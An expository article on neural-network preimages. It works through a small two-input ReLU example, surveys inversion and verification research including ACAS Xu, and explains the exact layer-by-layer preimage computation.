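# Neural-network preimages as a tool for finding which inputs lead to a given decision

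## What a preimage is, and a small network to work with

The preimage of a decision is the set of all inputs for which a trained neural network makes that decision. If a network classifies loan applications as "accept" or "reject", the preimage of "accept" contains every application, real or hypothetical, that the network would accept. Researchers compute or bound these sets to find where a network's decisions change, to measure how much of the input space each decision takes up, and to check whether an unwanted decision can occur. The idea comes from elementary set theory and applies to every function, but the preimages of neural networks are hard to compute because even a modest network can divide its input space into an enormous number of pieces.

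### Networks, scores and decisions

A feed-forward neural network is a function f that takes a list of input numbers and returns a list of output numbers. Each of its layers multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and then applies a simple function, the activation function, to every number separately. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so questions about a trained network's decisions are questions about a single, fixed function.

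Most work on preimages concerns one activation function, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It is defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The final layer usually has no ReLU, and its outputs are the network's scores. A rule turns these scores into a decision. When there are several scores, the usual rule picks the class with the highest one. For example, *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that takes a position in a square, computes a score for each of four parking lots, and assigns the position to the lot with the highest score. When there is only one score, the rule compares it with a threshold.

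The network that serves as the worked example from here on has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one score:

s = 1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)

The decision is "accept" when s ≥ 0 and "reject" when s < 0. Both inputs range from 0 to 2, so the input domain (the set of allowed inputs) is the box [0,2]×[0,2]. A box is a set defined by a lower and an upper limit on each input. The network's weights were chosen rather than learned through training, and they are simple enough for a reader to check everything by hand. One can think of x1 and x2 as two sensors' readings of the same quantity. The network accepts when the readings roughly agree.

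| x1 | x2 | ReLU(x1 − x2) | ReLU(x2 − x1) | Score s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | accept |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | accept |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | accept |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | reject |

A ReLU neuron is on when its incoming number is positive and off otherwise. An input's activation pattern is the record of which neurons are on. A neuron that is on outputs its incoming number, and one that is off outputs zero, so the network reduces to a single linear formula for all inputs with the same pattern. In the example, when x1 > x2, the first neuron is on, the second is off, and s = 1 − x1 + x2. When x2 > x1, the first is off, the second is on, and s = 1 − x2 + x1. On the diagonal x1 = x2, both are off and s = 1. Both neurons are never on together, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive.

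A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns. The parking network has two hidden layers of 10 neurons each, so the limit is about a million, although many of those patterns may be impossible, as one of the four is here. Zhang and colleagues give this exponential growth as their reason for treating exact preimages as infeasible to compute for large networks.

The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides. A polyhedron is a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, and a polytope is a bounded polyhedron. Boxes and triangles are polytopes, but a half-plane is only a polyhedron because it is unbounded. A ReLU network therefore divides its input space into polyhedra and applies one linear formula on each.

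### Image and preimage

For a set X of inputs, the image f(X) is the set of all outputs that those inputs produce. For a set Y of outputs, the preimage runs the other way:

f⁻¹(Y) = {x : f(x) is in Y}

In the example, the image of the whole box is the interval from −1 to 1. The output set Y expresses the decision or property in question; for "accept" it is {s : s ≥ 0}. The preimage of a single decision is that decision's region.

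The notation f⁻¹ can be confusing because it also denotes an inverse function, but a preimage exists even when f has no inverse. A function has an inverse only if every output comes from exactly one input. Squaring has no inverse on the real numbers, since 2 and −2 both give 4, but the preimage of {4} is {−2, 2}, and the preimage of {−1} is the empty set. The example network has no inverse either. Both (0,0) and (1,1) score 1, so the input can't be recovered from the score, but the preimage of {1} is still defined and is the entire diagonal.

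A set X therefore always lies inside f⁻¹(f(X)), the preimage of its image, and is usually smaller, a general rule that Forets and Schilling (2023) state in *The inverse problem for neural networks*. For example, the image of the single input (1,1) is {1}, and the preimage of {1} contains (1,1) and every other point on the diagonal. Forets and Schilling also point out that for these networks even the preimage of a single output is in general unbounded. Without the box, the example's diagonal would extend to infinity in both directions. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues work with the restricted preimage, the part that lies inside a chosen input domain. From here on, "preimage" means this restricted preimage wherever an input domain is given.

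### The example's decision regions

At most one of the two ReLU terms is nonzero at any input, and that one equals |x1 − x2|. The score is therefore s = 1 − |x1 − x2|, so the network accepts exactly when |x1 − x2| ≤ 1.

Inside the box this condition describes a diagonal band between the lines x2 = x1 − 1 and x2 = x1 + 1. The network rejects in the two corners that remain. One is the triangle with corners (1,0), (2,0) and (2,1), where the first input is too large; the other has corners (0,1), (0,2) and (1,2), where the second is. Each triangle has two perpendicular sides of length 1 and so an area of 0.5. The box has area 4, which leaves 3 for the band. (The slanted edges belong to the band, since s = 0 counts as acceptance, but a line has no area.)

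The activation patterns divide the band along the diagonal into two halves of area 1.5, and on each half the condition s ≥ 0 is a single linear inequality. Together the halves happen to form one polytope with six corners. The region for "reject" consists of two pieces that do not touch, so it cannot be a single polytope. Forets and Schilling show that the preimage of a polyhedron under a piecewise linear network is always a union of polyhedra, though potentially of exponentially many.

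Most formal analysis of networks has the narrower aim of determining whether every input in a given set produces an output in a given set. This yes-or-no question is called a verification query. A "yes" comes with a proof that covers all the inputs, and a "no" normally comes with a counterexample. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, divide the methods into forward analysis, which starts from a set of inputs and checks the outputs, and backward analysis, which starts from a set of outputs and looks for the inputs that lead to them. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) observe in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* that most verification research has used forward analysis.

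If we ask whether the example network accepts every input in the box, the answer is no, with (2,0) as a counterexample. The answer would also be no for a network that rejected only a tiny region in one corner, or for one that rejected nearly everything. The band shows that the network accepts three quarters of the box, that only the difference between the inputs matters, and that there are two separate ways to be rejected. We can then answer further queries without analyzing the network again. The network accepts all of the smaller box [0.5,1.2]×[0.5,1.2], because the inputs there differ by at most 0.7. It does not accept all of [0,0.5]×[0,1.2], because that box contains (0,1.2), where the inputs differ by 1.2.

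### Where the idea came from

Computing preimages, which engineers call set inversion, predates its use on neural networks. Jaulin and Walter (1993), in *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations*, sought all parameter values of a physical model that agree with the measurements to within known error limits. The function f maps parameters to errors, Y is the set of acceptable errors, and the answer is f⁻¹(Y). Their algorithm, SIVIA (set inversion via interval analysis), starts from one large box of candidates and uses interval arithmetic to compute a range guaranteed to contain every output the box can produce. If the range lies inside Y, the whole box belongs to the preimage. If the range misses Y, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and tests each half, continuing until the undecided boxes are narrower than a chosen tolerance.

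The example network accepts every input in the square [0,1]×[0,1], but interval arithmetic leaves the square undecided. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1 there, so the computed bounds on the score are −1 and 1. These bounds are loose because interval arithmetic ignores the link between the two neurons and allows both terms to be 1 at once. Cutting the square into quarters is enough to show that the network accepts all of it. On [0,0.5]×[0,0.5] each term is at most 0.5, so s ≥ 0. On [0,0.5]×[0.5,1] the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1, so s ≥ 0, and the other two quarters follow by symmetry. In the rejected corner, the box [1.75,2]×[0,0.25] has scores between −1 and −0.5, so the algorithm discards it. Boxes that straddle a slanted edge of the band stay undecided, however small they are.

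SIVIA therefore ends with two sets. The boxes that passed the test form an under-approximation, a set that lies wholly inside the preimage. Adding the undecided boxes gives an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole preimage. Jaulin and Walter contrasted this with random sampling and grids, which may miss a small region however long they run. But SIVIA's computing time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Jaulin and Walter thought of realistic problems as having fewer than ten parameters, whereas even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels.

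Early research on neural networks sought only a single input that produces a desired output. Standard training computes how the error changes with the weights and adjusts the weights. Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, computed how the error changes with the inputs and adjusted the inputs instead. Linden and Kindermann (1989) developed a similar search in *Inversion of multilayer nets* and noted that its result depends on the starting point. In the example network, suppose the target is a score of 0.5. A search that moves in small steps from (2,0) ends near (1.25,0.75), and one from (0,2) ends near (0.75,1.25). Both answers are correct, but neither reveals the two line segments that make up the full preimage. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, called the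 problem ill-posed because one output corresponds to many inputs. *Inversion of feedforward neural networks*, a survey by Jensen, Reed and colleagues (1999), includes evolutionary methods that find many such points at once, though the result is still a collection of points rather than the full preimage.

Researchers began to study whole regions of inputs through rule extraction, the attempt to restate a trained network as rules that people can read. *Neural network explanation using inversion* presents HYPINV, an algorithm that uses inversion to find rules in the form of hyperplanes, the flat boundaries between one answer and another. Forets and Schilling trace the result about unions of polyhedra to earlier work by Maire on rule extraction. Networks of that period used smooth S-shaped activation functions, so Maire had to replace these with piecewise linear approximations. Forets and Schilling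 suspect that this is why few people remembered the work by the time ReLU made the result exact.

Researchers later returned to preimages to study what information a network discards. *The Preimage of Rectifier Network Activities* (Carlsson, Azizpour and colleagues, 2017) gave a procedure for computing every input that produces a given set of activities in a layer of a ReLU network. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) described the shapes this set can take for a single ReLU layer. Each positive output fixes one linear equation on the input, and each zero output imposes only an inequality. The preimage is a single point, a bounded polytope or an unbounded set, depending on how many of the equations are independent and how the inequalities are arranged. In the example network, the first layer's preimages are always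 unbounded. The outputs (0.5, 0), for instance, fix x1 − x2 = 0.5 but leave x1 + x2 free.

Behrmann and colleagues also used this freedom to alter an image of a handwritten 3 in a network whose first layer had 100 ReLU neurons. They made one version that looked like a 6 and another that looked like a 4, and the first layer's outputs were identical for all three images. The later layers therefore received the same numbers each time, so the network's final output was the same too.

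Engineers rarely care about a single output point, since a decision covers a whole range of scores. In 2019 Dathathri, Gao and Murray, in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, computed under- and over-approximations for sets of outputs and expressed them as short logical formulas. One of their test cases was a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing left or right. They gave "What makes the cart go left?" as an example of a question that forward methods cannot answer directly. For each of the two actions they obtained an over-approximation made of just two half-spaces, in under five minutes. They described their method as a general tool for analysing networks, but noted that direct verification is preferable when there are only a few simple properties to check.

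The following year, in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Matoba and Fleuret computed exact preimages for a small network that advises pilots how to turn away from another aircraft. They argued that preimages generalise verification, because researchers can use them to answer the same yes-or-no questions and also more detailed ones, such as which positions the two aircraft can reach if the pilot keeps following the advice.

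## Turning a question about a network into a set of outputs

Computing a preimage requires first choosing an output set Y and an input domain. For the example network, these were {s : s ≥ 0} and the box [0,2]×[0,2]. Mistakes are easier to make when a network outputs several scores, and later steps will not reveal them, because a program can compute the preimage of the wrong set without error.

### Output sets built from linear inequalities

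Most methods need Y to be a polyhedron or a union of a few polyhedra, because its preimage under a ReLU network is then also a union of polyhedra. If the network picks the highest of K scores y_1, …, y_K, the set for "class i wins" is a polyhedron defined by K − 1 linear inequalities, y_i − y_j ≥ 0 for each other class j. In the parking network of Zhang and colleagues, the region for lot 1 is the preimage of the set where y_1 − y_2, y_1 − y_3 and y_1 − y_4 are all at least 0.

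Some networks pick the lowest score instead. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced a verifier of the same name and used it to check ten properties of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks score five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score, so the set for "clear of conflict" requires y_j − y_i ≥ 0 for every other advisory j, where i is clear of conflict. Using the highest-score version, y_i − y_j ≥ 0, would give the region where clear of conflict is the worst option.

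Other common questions translate as follows, with z for the scores of a second network where there is one.

| Question | Output set | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Class i wins | y_i − y_j ≥ 0 for every j ≠ i | one polyhedron |
| One of several classes wins | the union of those classes' sets | one polyhedron per class |
| A predicted quantity lies in a band | a ≤ y ≤ b | an interval |
| Classes i and j nearly tie for first place | −ε ≤ y_i − y_j ≤ ε, and both are at least y_k for every other k | one polyhedron |
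| Two networks disagree | y_k is the highest y, but z_j > z_k, for some k and j | up to K(K − 1) polyhedra |

Matoba and Fleuret prove that the preimage of a union is the union of the preimages, and the same holds for intersections, so we can compute each class's region separately and combine them afterwards. One ACAS Xu property allows either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" in a certain situation, so its output set is the union of two polyhedra. Another property forbids strong turns in either direction. For this one, it is simpler to describe the forbidden outputs, which are also a union of two polyhedra, and check that no input in the domain leads to them.

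In the example network, the preimage of the range 0.25 ≤ s ≤ 0.75 is two strips, one on each side of the diagonal, with a total area of 1.5. A network with a single score has a near-tie when that score is close to the threshold. In the example, −0.1 ≤ s ≤ 0.1 when the two inputs differ by 0.9 to 1.1. These inputs form two thin strips along the decision boundary, with a total area of 0.4, a tenth of the box.

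Disagreement matters when engineers prune a network (remove weights to make it smaller) and want the new version to behave like the old one. They can treat the two versions as one network that outputs both lists of scores. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) compares two definitions of "behaves like". Under ε-equivalence, the scores of the two networks differ by less than ε at every input. Under Top-1 equivalence, the winning class is always the same. Suppose pruning changes the constant 1 in the example network to 0.9. The scores then differ by 0.1 everywhere, so the networks are ε-equivalent for ε = 0.2. Yet they make different decisions wherever the inputs differ by more than 0.9 and at most 1, an area of 0.21, or about 5% of the box. Teuber and colleagues also found queries on real networks where the answer depended on which definition was used.

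Until recently, the standard file format for such questions could not express a comparison of two networks. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) describes a new version and notes that version 1.0 assumed a single network. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), version 2.0 allows several networks and nonlinear operations, and the competing tools could handle most of the benchmarks written in it.

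### Confidence thresholds

Many classifiers pass their scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities:

p_i = e^(y_i) / (e^(y_1) + … + e^(y_K))

Softmax does not change which class comes first, so Matoba and Fleuret leave it out when only the winning class matters. It can't be left out of a question such as "where does the network give class i a probability of at least 0.9?" Let τ be the threshold and m_j = y_i − y_j the margin over rival j. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(y_i) shows that p_i ≥ τ holds exactly when

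Σ e^(−m_j) ≤ (1 − τ)/τ, where the sum runs over all rivals j.

With two classes, the sum has one term and the condition becomes the linear inequality m ≥ ln(τ/(1 − τ)). With three or more classes, larger margins over some classes can offset a small margin over another. The set then has a curved boundary, so it is not a polyhedron.

We can still enclose this set between two polyhedra. If the whole sum is at most (1 − τ)/τ, then so is each term, and every margin must be at least log(τ/(1 − τ)). This gives the outer polyhedron. For the inner one, we require each of the K − 1 terms to be at most an equal share of the limit, so every margin must be at least log((K − 1)τ/(1 − τ)). For four classes and τ = 0.9, every margin must be at least 2.20 in the outer polyhedron and at least 3.30 in the inner one.

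Teuber and colleagues use the outer polyhedron and derive how loose it is. With four classes, it admits outputs with a probability as low as 0.75, when all three margins are 2.20. It gets looser as classes are added, and by the same formula it admits probabilities below 1% when there are 1,000 classes. The inner polyhedron instead excludes some outputs that meet the threshold. For example, it excludes margins of 2.5, 10 and 10, which give a probability of 0.92, because the first margin is below 3.30. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) replaces softmax with a piecewise linear approximation. The approximation's error can reach about 0.27 for four classes, compared with 0.15 for the outer polyhedron at τ = 0.9.

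The preimage of the inner polyhedron therefore under-approximates the region where the network is confident, and the preimage of the outer polyhedron over-approximates it, even if a program computes both preimages exactly.

### The input domain

The output set usually defines what the network should do, and the domain defines the situations where this applies. Two of the ACAS Xu properties have the same output set, "clear of conflict does not have the lowest score", and differ only in their domains. In both, the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost directly ahead of the aircraft carrying the system. In one it is flying towards that aircraft, and in the other it is flying away at a lower speed.

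Such a domain is a box in five dimensions: distance, two angles and two speeds. Some situations need more than one box. For example, another property concerns aircraft that are not ahead, so the angle can lie in either of two separate intervals. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that writing properties for this system takes an expert in collision avoidance, who may still overlook corner cases.

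### Four kinds of query

Matoba and Fleuret sort the formal questions about a network f into four types. The last column applies each to the example network.

| Query | Given | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | input set X, output set Y | yes or no | Does the network accept all of [0,1]×[0,1]? Yes |
| Reachability | input set X | the image f(X) | On [0,1]×[0,1] the scores run from 0 to 1 |
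| Inversion | one output y | f⁻¹({y}) | A score of 0.5 comes from two line segments |
| Preimage | output set Y | f⁻¹(Y) | A score of at least 0 comes from the diagonal band |

In one definition of verification, Y is the set of unwanted outputs, and the property holds when f⁻¹(Y) and X share no points. Zhang and colleagues put the set of wanted outputs in the same place in their query. Mixing up the two conventions means checking the opposite property.

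Matoba and Fleuret's claim that preimages generalise verification follows from the definitions. The preimage f⁻¹(Y) is the set of all inputs whose outputs lie in Y, so every input in X produces an output in Y exactly when X lies inside f⁻¹(Y). One exact preimage is therefore enough to check this property for every X within the input domain. Reachability analysis computes the image f(X) instead, which is enough to check the property for every Y, but only for that X.

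When the preimage consists of many pieces, X can lie inside it without lying inside any single piece. The example network accepts all of [0.5,1.2]×[0.5,1.2], but the diagonal cuts this square in two, so neither half of the band contains it. It is easier to test whether X overlaps any piece of the preimage of the unwanted outputs. If there is no overlap, the property holds. When X is a box, each test is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

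We can't determine where s ≥ 0.5 from the region where s ≥ 0 alone, so a new output set usually requires a new preimage. We can intersect the decision regions of two networks to find where the networks disagree, but we can't tell whether their scores differ by less than ε, because the regions don't include the scores. Questions that compare two inputs to the same network are even harder. To check whether every pair of nearby inputs receives similar scores, Katz and colleagues placed two copies of the network side by side. This doubled the number of ReLU neurons, and they could prove the property only for small networks.

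Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, which means that every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Finding all such inputs is the same as computing an exact preimage. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) calls this task AllDNN-Verification, and *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes it as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

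Matoba and Fleuret conjectured that computing a preimage takes roughly as much work as one verification, since both may have to consider every activation pattern. In practice, a verifier can often skip most of these patterns, whereas an algorithm for exact preimages has to record every piece of the preimage. The verifier can stop at the first violation, and Katz and colleagues often found that fixing the signs of about 10% of the neurons determined the rest.

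### What an approximation can settle

For large networks, only approximations of the preimage are available, and each kind can prove either a yes or a no answer to a query, but not both. The table uses the query "does every input in X give an output in Y?" The wanted preimage is f⁻¹(Y), and the unwanted preimage is the rest of the input domain.

| Available set | Proves it if | Refutes it if | Leaves it open if |
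|---|---|---|---|
| Under-approximation of the wanted preimage | X lies inside the set | never | part of X lies outside |
| Over-approximation of the wanted preimage | never | part of X lies outside the set | X lies inside |
| Under-approximation of the unwanted preimage | never | X overlaps the set | there is no overlap |
| Over-approximation of the unwanted preimage | X does not overlap the set | never | there is an overlap |

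In the example network, the squares [0,1]×[0,1] and [1,2]×[1,2] together form an under-approximation of the region for "accept". From them we can conclude that the network accepts all of [0.2,0.8]×[0.2,0.8], but not that it accepts all of [0.5,1.2]×[0.5,1.2], although it does. The other two quarters of the box form an over-approximation of the region for "reject". Apart from shared edges, this gives the same information, because an under-approximation of what we want is always the complement of an over-approximation of what we don't want.

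This qualifies a remark by Zhang and colleagues, who write that over-approximations can't be used for sound quantitative verification, which means proving that at least a given share of the inputs has the property. That is true of over-approximations of the wanted preimage, because they include inputs that lack the property. An over-approximation of the unwanted preimage does work. The two quarters that contain all the rejected inputs have a total area of 2, so the network must accept at least half of the box. (The true share is three quarters.)

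### What a verifier returns

A verifier normally searches for a violation. If Reluplex finds one, it reports SAT and the input that causes it. If it proves that none exists, it reports UNSAT, so UNSAT is the good result. If it runs out of time, it reports neither. Kwiatkowska and Zhang distinguish complete methods, which always reach a conclusion, from incomplete ones, which may return "unknown" even when there is no violation, because their bounds on the outputs are too loose.

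Counterexamples can be useful in themselves. For one ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues found an input on which the network contradicted the lookup table it was trained to reproduce. This confirmed a fault that had appeared in simulations, and they reported that retraining would address it. Proofs, however, may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. *VNN-LIB 2.0* notes that solvers often treat a network's numbers as exact real numbers, whereas computers use limited precision. The same problem applies to a preimage computed with exact numbers.

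A verifier can approximate a preimage if we call it enough times. We divide the domain into cells and run the verifier on each one. The cells for which it proves the property form an under-approximation, as in SIVIA. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used verifiers this way to find which advisories a network could give in each part of its domain. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports similar work on ACAS Xu, in which Reluplex proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of them, the network can't give any wrong advisory. In the other 52, the proofs rule out only particular wrong advisories.

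Cells that straddle a boundary between decisions are again the difficulty. Matoba and Fleuret laid a regular grid over a collision-avoidance problem with three inputs. With 40 divisions per input (64,000 cells), the network made different decisions at the corners of 5.1% of the cells. With 200 divisions per input (8 million cells), the share was still 1.0%. Julian and Kochenderfer did get a usable result with an irregular grid.

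### Computing once and asking often

Engineers had split ACAS Xu into 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Katz and colleagues ran 171 separate checks on ten properties, most of which apply to only some of the networks. Matoba and Fleuret give as a reason to prefer preimages that Katz and colleagues needed "a suite of 45 tests", but 45 is the number of networks.

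These checks make a weaker case for preimages than one might expect. Thirty-six of the networks were checked against the same four properties. One limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1,500, one requires that this score is never the highest, and two require that it is never the lowest. Only the last two share an output set, so three preimages would replace four verifier calls for each network.

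Katz and colleagues also ran a set of robustness tests, where the argument is much stronger. For each of five inputs to one network, they tested whether the advisory could change within each of five distances. All 25 queries concern the network's five decision regions. Once we have those regions, we can find the exact distance at which the advisory changes for any input. Reluplex can only narrow this distance down through repeated calls. For one of the five inputs, the tests placed it between 0.025 and 0.05.

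A preimage has to cover a large domain to serve many queries, and it can then take too long to compute. The property that forbids strong turns covered every distance up to 60,760 feet and every angle, and Reluplex ran out of time on it. The preimage of "strong turn" over the same domain would show immediately whether the property holds, so computing it is at least as hard as checking the property. The property about an aircraft ahead that is flying away has a narrow domain, and Reluplex proved it for 42 networks in about five minutes each. Retraining also makes every stored preimage of the old network obsolete.

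A single verifier call is the better choice when there are only a few properties, when each has its own output set, when the domain is small, or when one counterexample would be enough to reject the network. Computing preimages is better when many input sets share a few output sets and the network stays fixed, or when the question is about the preimage itself, such as its size or shape.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

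Neither method protects against a badly chosen question. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. This property failed for 35 of the 36 networks they tested, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. If that advisory was a turn, "clear of conflict" can score badly even when there is no danger. The violations were real, but engineers later judged the behaviour acceptable.

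A poorly chosen domain can hide rejected inputs or include impossible ones. The example network accepts everything in [0,1]×[0,1], so checking only that region would reveal no rejections. On the full box, it rejects a quarter of the area. But if the two sensors can never differ by more than 0.5 in practice, all the rejected inputs are impossible, and that figure is irrelevant to how the network will behave in use. Many verification queries use a small ball around a known input as their domain, and Teuber and colleagues cite the criticism that such balls may not correspond to anything meaningful.

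Even the choice between ≤ and < can matter. Suppose we want to check that the network rejects nothing in [0,1]×[0,1], but we describe the unwanted outputs as s ≤ 0 rather than s < 0. A verifier will return (1,0) as a counterexample, even though the score there is exactly 0 and the network accepts it.

Thresholds can also be so strict that a proof covers almost nothing. Teuber and colleagues wanted to show that pruned networks agree with the originals wherever the originals are sufficiently confident. For three of their networks, the verifiers they compared succeeded only when the required confidence was 1 − 10⁻⁷. Teuber and colleagues called this guarantee "extremely limited".

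## Computing the exact preimage layer by layer

A network is a chain of simple functions, so a program can compute a preimage by working back through them one at a time. Matoba and Fleuret describe this procedure for ReLU networks. It starts from the output set Y and finds all the numbers that could enter the last layer and lead into Y. These numbers become the output set for the layer before, and so on back to the input. If f applies the layers f_1, f_2, …, f_L in that order, then

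f⁻¹(Y) = f_1⁻¹(f_2⁻¹(… f_L⁻¹(Y) …))

With two layers, f_2(f_1(x)) lies in Y exactly when f_1(x) lies in f_2⁻¹(Y), even if neither layer has an inverse. The same argument extends to any number of layers, so the program needs only a rule for linear layers and a rule for ReLU layers.

### The rules for linear and ReLU layers

We can write a polyhedron as {y : Ay ≤ b}, where each row of the matrix A and the matching entry of b give one inequality. A linear layer computes y = Wx + c from its weights W and biases c. Substituting this into the inequalities gives its preimage:

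{x : AWx ≤ b − Ac}

The number of inequalities stays the same, and the program never has to invert W. Some of the new inequalities may be redundant. Others may contradict each other, as Forets and Schilling note, and then the preimage is empty.

For a layer of n ReLU neurons, the rule depends on the signs of the incoming numbers. Let ν be a list of n zeros and ones, with ν_i = 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off, and let D_ν be the matrix with ν on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For every x with these signs, ReLU(x) = D_ν x, which is linear. The preimage is the union, over all 2ⁿ choices of ν, of the sets

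{x : A D_ν x ≤ b, with x_i ≥ 0 where ν_i = 1 and x_i ≤ 0 where ν_i = 0}

Forets and Schilling work through a case with two neurons, where Y is the band 0 ≤ −0.46y1 + 0.32y2 ≤ 1. If both neurons are on, the preimage contains the part of the band where x1 and x2 are both positive. If only the second is on, the first term disappears and x2 must lie between 0 and 3.125. If only the first is on, the band requires −0.46x1 ≥ 0, which contradicts x1 > 0, so this piece is empty. If both are off, the output is (0,0), which lies in the band, so every input where x1 and x2 are both nonpositive belongs to the preimage.

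A single ReLU layer can thus split one polyhedron into 2ⁿ pieces. The preimage of a union is the union of the preimages, so the program can carry each piece back separately. Each piece can split again at the next ReLU layer, so the number of pieces can multiply with each layer.

### Other kinds of layers

Many networks contain other operations, which Matoba and Fleuret first rewrite as linear and ReLU layers. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Each output is a weighted sum, so a convolution is a linear layer. Average pooling is linear for the same reason. After training, batch normalization only rescales numbers, so its constants can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights. Dropout switches off random neurons during training and does nothing afterwards.

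Max-pooling keeps the largest number in a group. For two numbers, max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), and finding the largest of four takes three such steps. A max-pooling layer therefore adds ReLU neurons, which increases the number of activation patterns.

A residual block adds its own input to its output, so it computes W2 ReLU(W1x) + x. Once we fix the signs of W1x, the block is the linear function (W2 D_ν W1 + I)x, where I is the identity matrix. The preimage is again a union over ν of the sets of x where A(W2 D_ν W1 + I)x ≤ b and the entries of W1x have the chosen signs.

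Softmax doesn't fit this scheme, but it keeps the scores in the same order, so we can drop it when only the highest-scoring class matters.

### The example network by hand

The example network has a linear layer, a ReLU layer and another linear layer. The first computes z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2 − x1. The ReLU layer turns these into h1 and h2, and the last layer computes s = 1 − h1 − h2. We want the preimage of s ≥ 0.

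Going back through the last layer gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1. The ReLU rule then gives one piece for each of the four activation patterns. Substituting z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2 − x1 turns each piece into conditions on the inputs.

| Neurons on | Condition on z1 and z2 | Condition on the inputs | Area in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0, z1 + z2 ≤ 1 | x1 = x2 | 0 |
| first only | 0 ≤ z1 ≤ 1, z2 ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 1 | 1.5 |
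| second only | z1 ≤ 0, 0 ≤ z2 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ x2 − x1 ≤ 1 | 1.5 |
| neither | z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 = x2 | 0 |

The two polytopes with area 1.5 are the halves of the diagonal band. The other two patterns give only the line x1 = x2, which both halves already contain, so we can discard them. The "both on" pattern appears even though the two neurons can't both receive positive numbers, because the rule uses ≥ and ≤ and so counts an incoming zero as both on and off. This doesn't affect the result, since ReLU(0) = 0 either way.

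For "reject", we start from s ≤ 0, which includes the boundary, and get h1 + h2 ≥ 1. The pattern with neither neuron on is impossible because it requires 0 ≥ 1. We can rule out the pattern with both on only one step later, at the inputs. Nonnegative z1 and z2 can add up to at least 1, but no input produces such values because z1 + z2 is always 0. The remaining patterns give x1 − x2 ≥ 1 and x2 − x1 ≥ 1, the two rejected triangles.

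### Empty pieces, shared boundaries and rounding

In experiments, Forets and Schilling found that most pieces are also empty in larger networks with many neurons per layer. A linear program can test whether a piece is empty. Running this test after every layer is worthwhile because, if 10 ReLU neurons lie further back, a single empty piece can otherwise produce 1,024 more. Keeping empty pieces takes more time and memory but doesn't make the answer wrong. If every piece is empty, this proves that no input leads to the given set of outputs. For example, Forets and Schilling trained a small network to approximate x²/20 and found that the preimage of {y : y ≤ 0} was empty, which proved that the network never outputs a negative number.

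A program can safely discard a pattern if the whole region of inputs with that pattern is flat, meaning it has no volume, as with the diagonal above, because neighbouring regions cover the same points. But discarding every flat piece of the preimage can lose valid inputs. The example network scores at least 1 only on the diagonal, so all four pieces of the preimage for that score are flat. A program that dropped them would report that no input reaches this score.

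Neighbouring pieces also share their boundaries, which doesn't affect the area but does affect point counts. Of the 25 points in the box whose coordinates are multiples of 0.5, the network accepts 19. Each half of the band contains 12, and adding the halves gives 24 because the five points on the diagonal are counted twice. Likewise, the closed regions for "accept" and "reject" both contain the inputs that score exactly 0.

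Pieces can also overlap completely. Suppose a neuron in the first layer is off throughout the box, and a neuron in the second layer has no bias and receives only the first neuron's output. The second neuron's incoming number is then 0 everywhere, so the neuron counts as both on and off, and every piece of the preimage appears twice. Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, report that such neurons are common in practice. They avoid the duplicates by always counting zero as off.

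Rounding errors can create or destroy pieces. Suppose the second neuron in the example computes (1 + ε)x2 − x1 instead of x2 − x1, for some tiny ε > 0. Both neurons are now on when x1 lies between x2 and (1 + ε)x2. The line x1 = x2 becomes a sliver with an area of about 2ε, and the preimage has three pieces instead of two. An error in the other direction can make a thin but real piece look empty. If the program discards that piece, the computed preimage will omit some inputs that lead to the decision.

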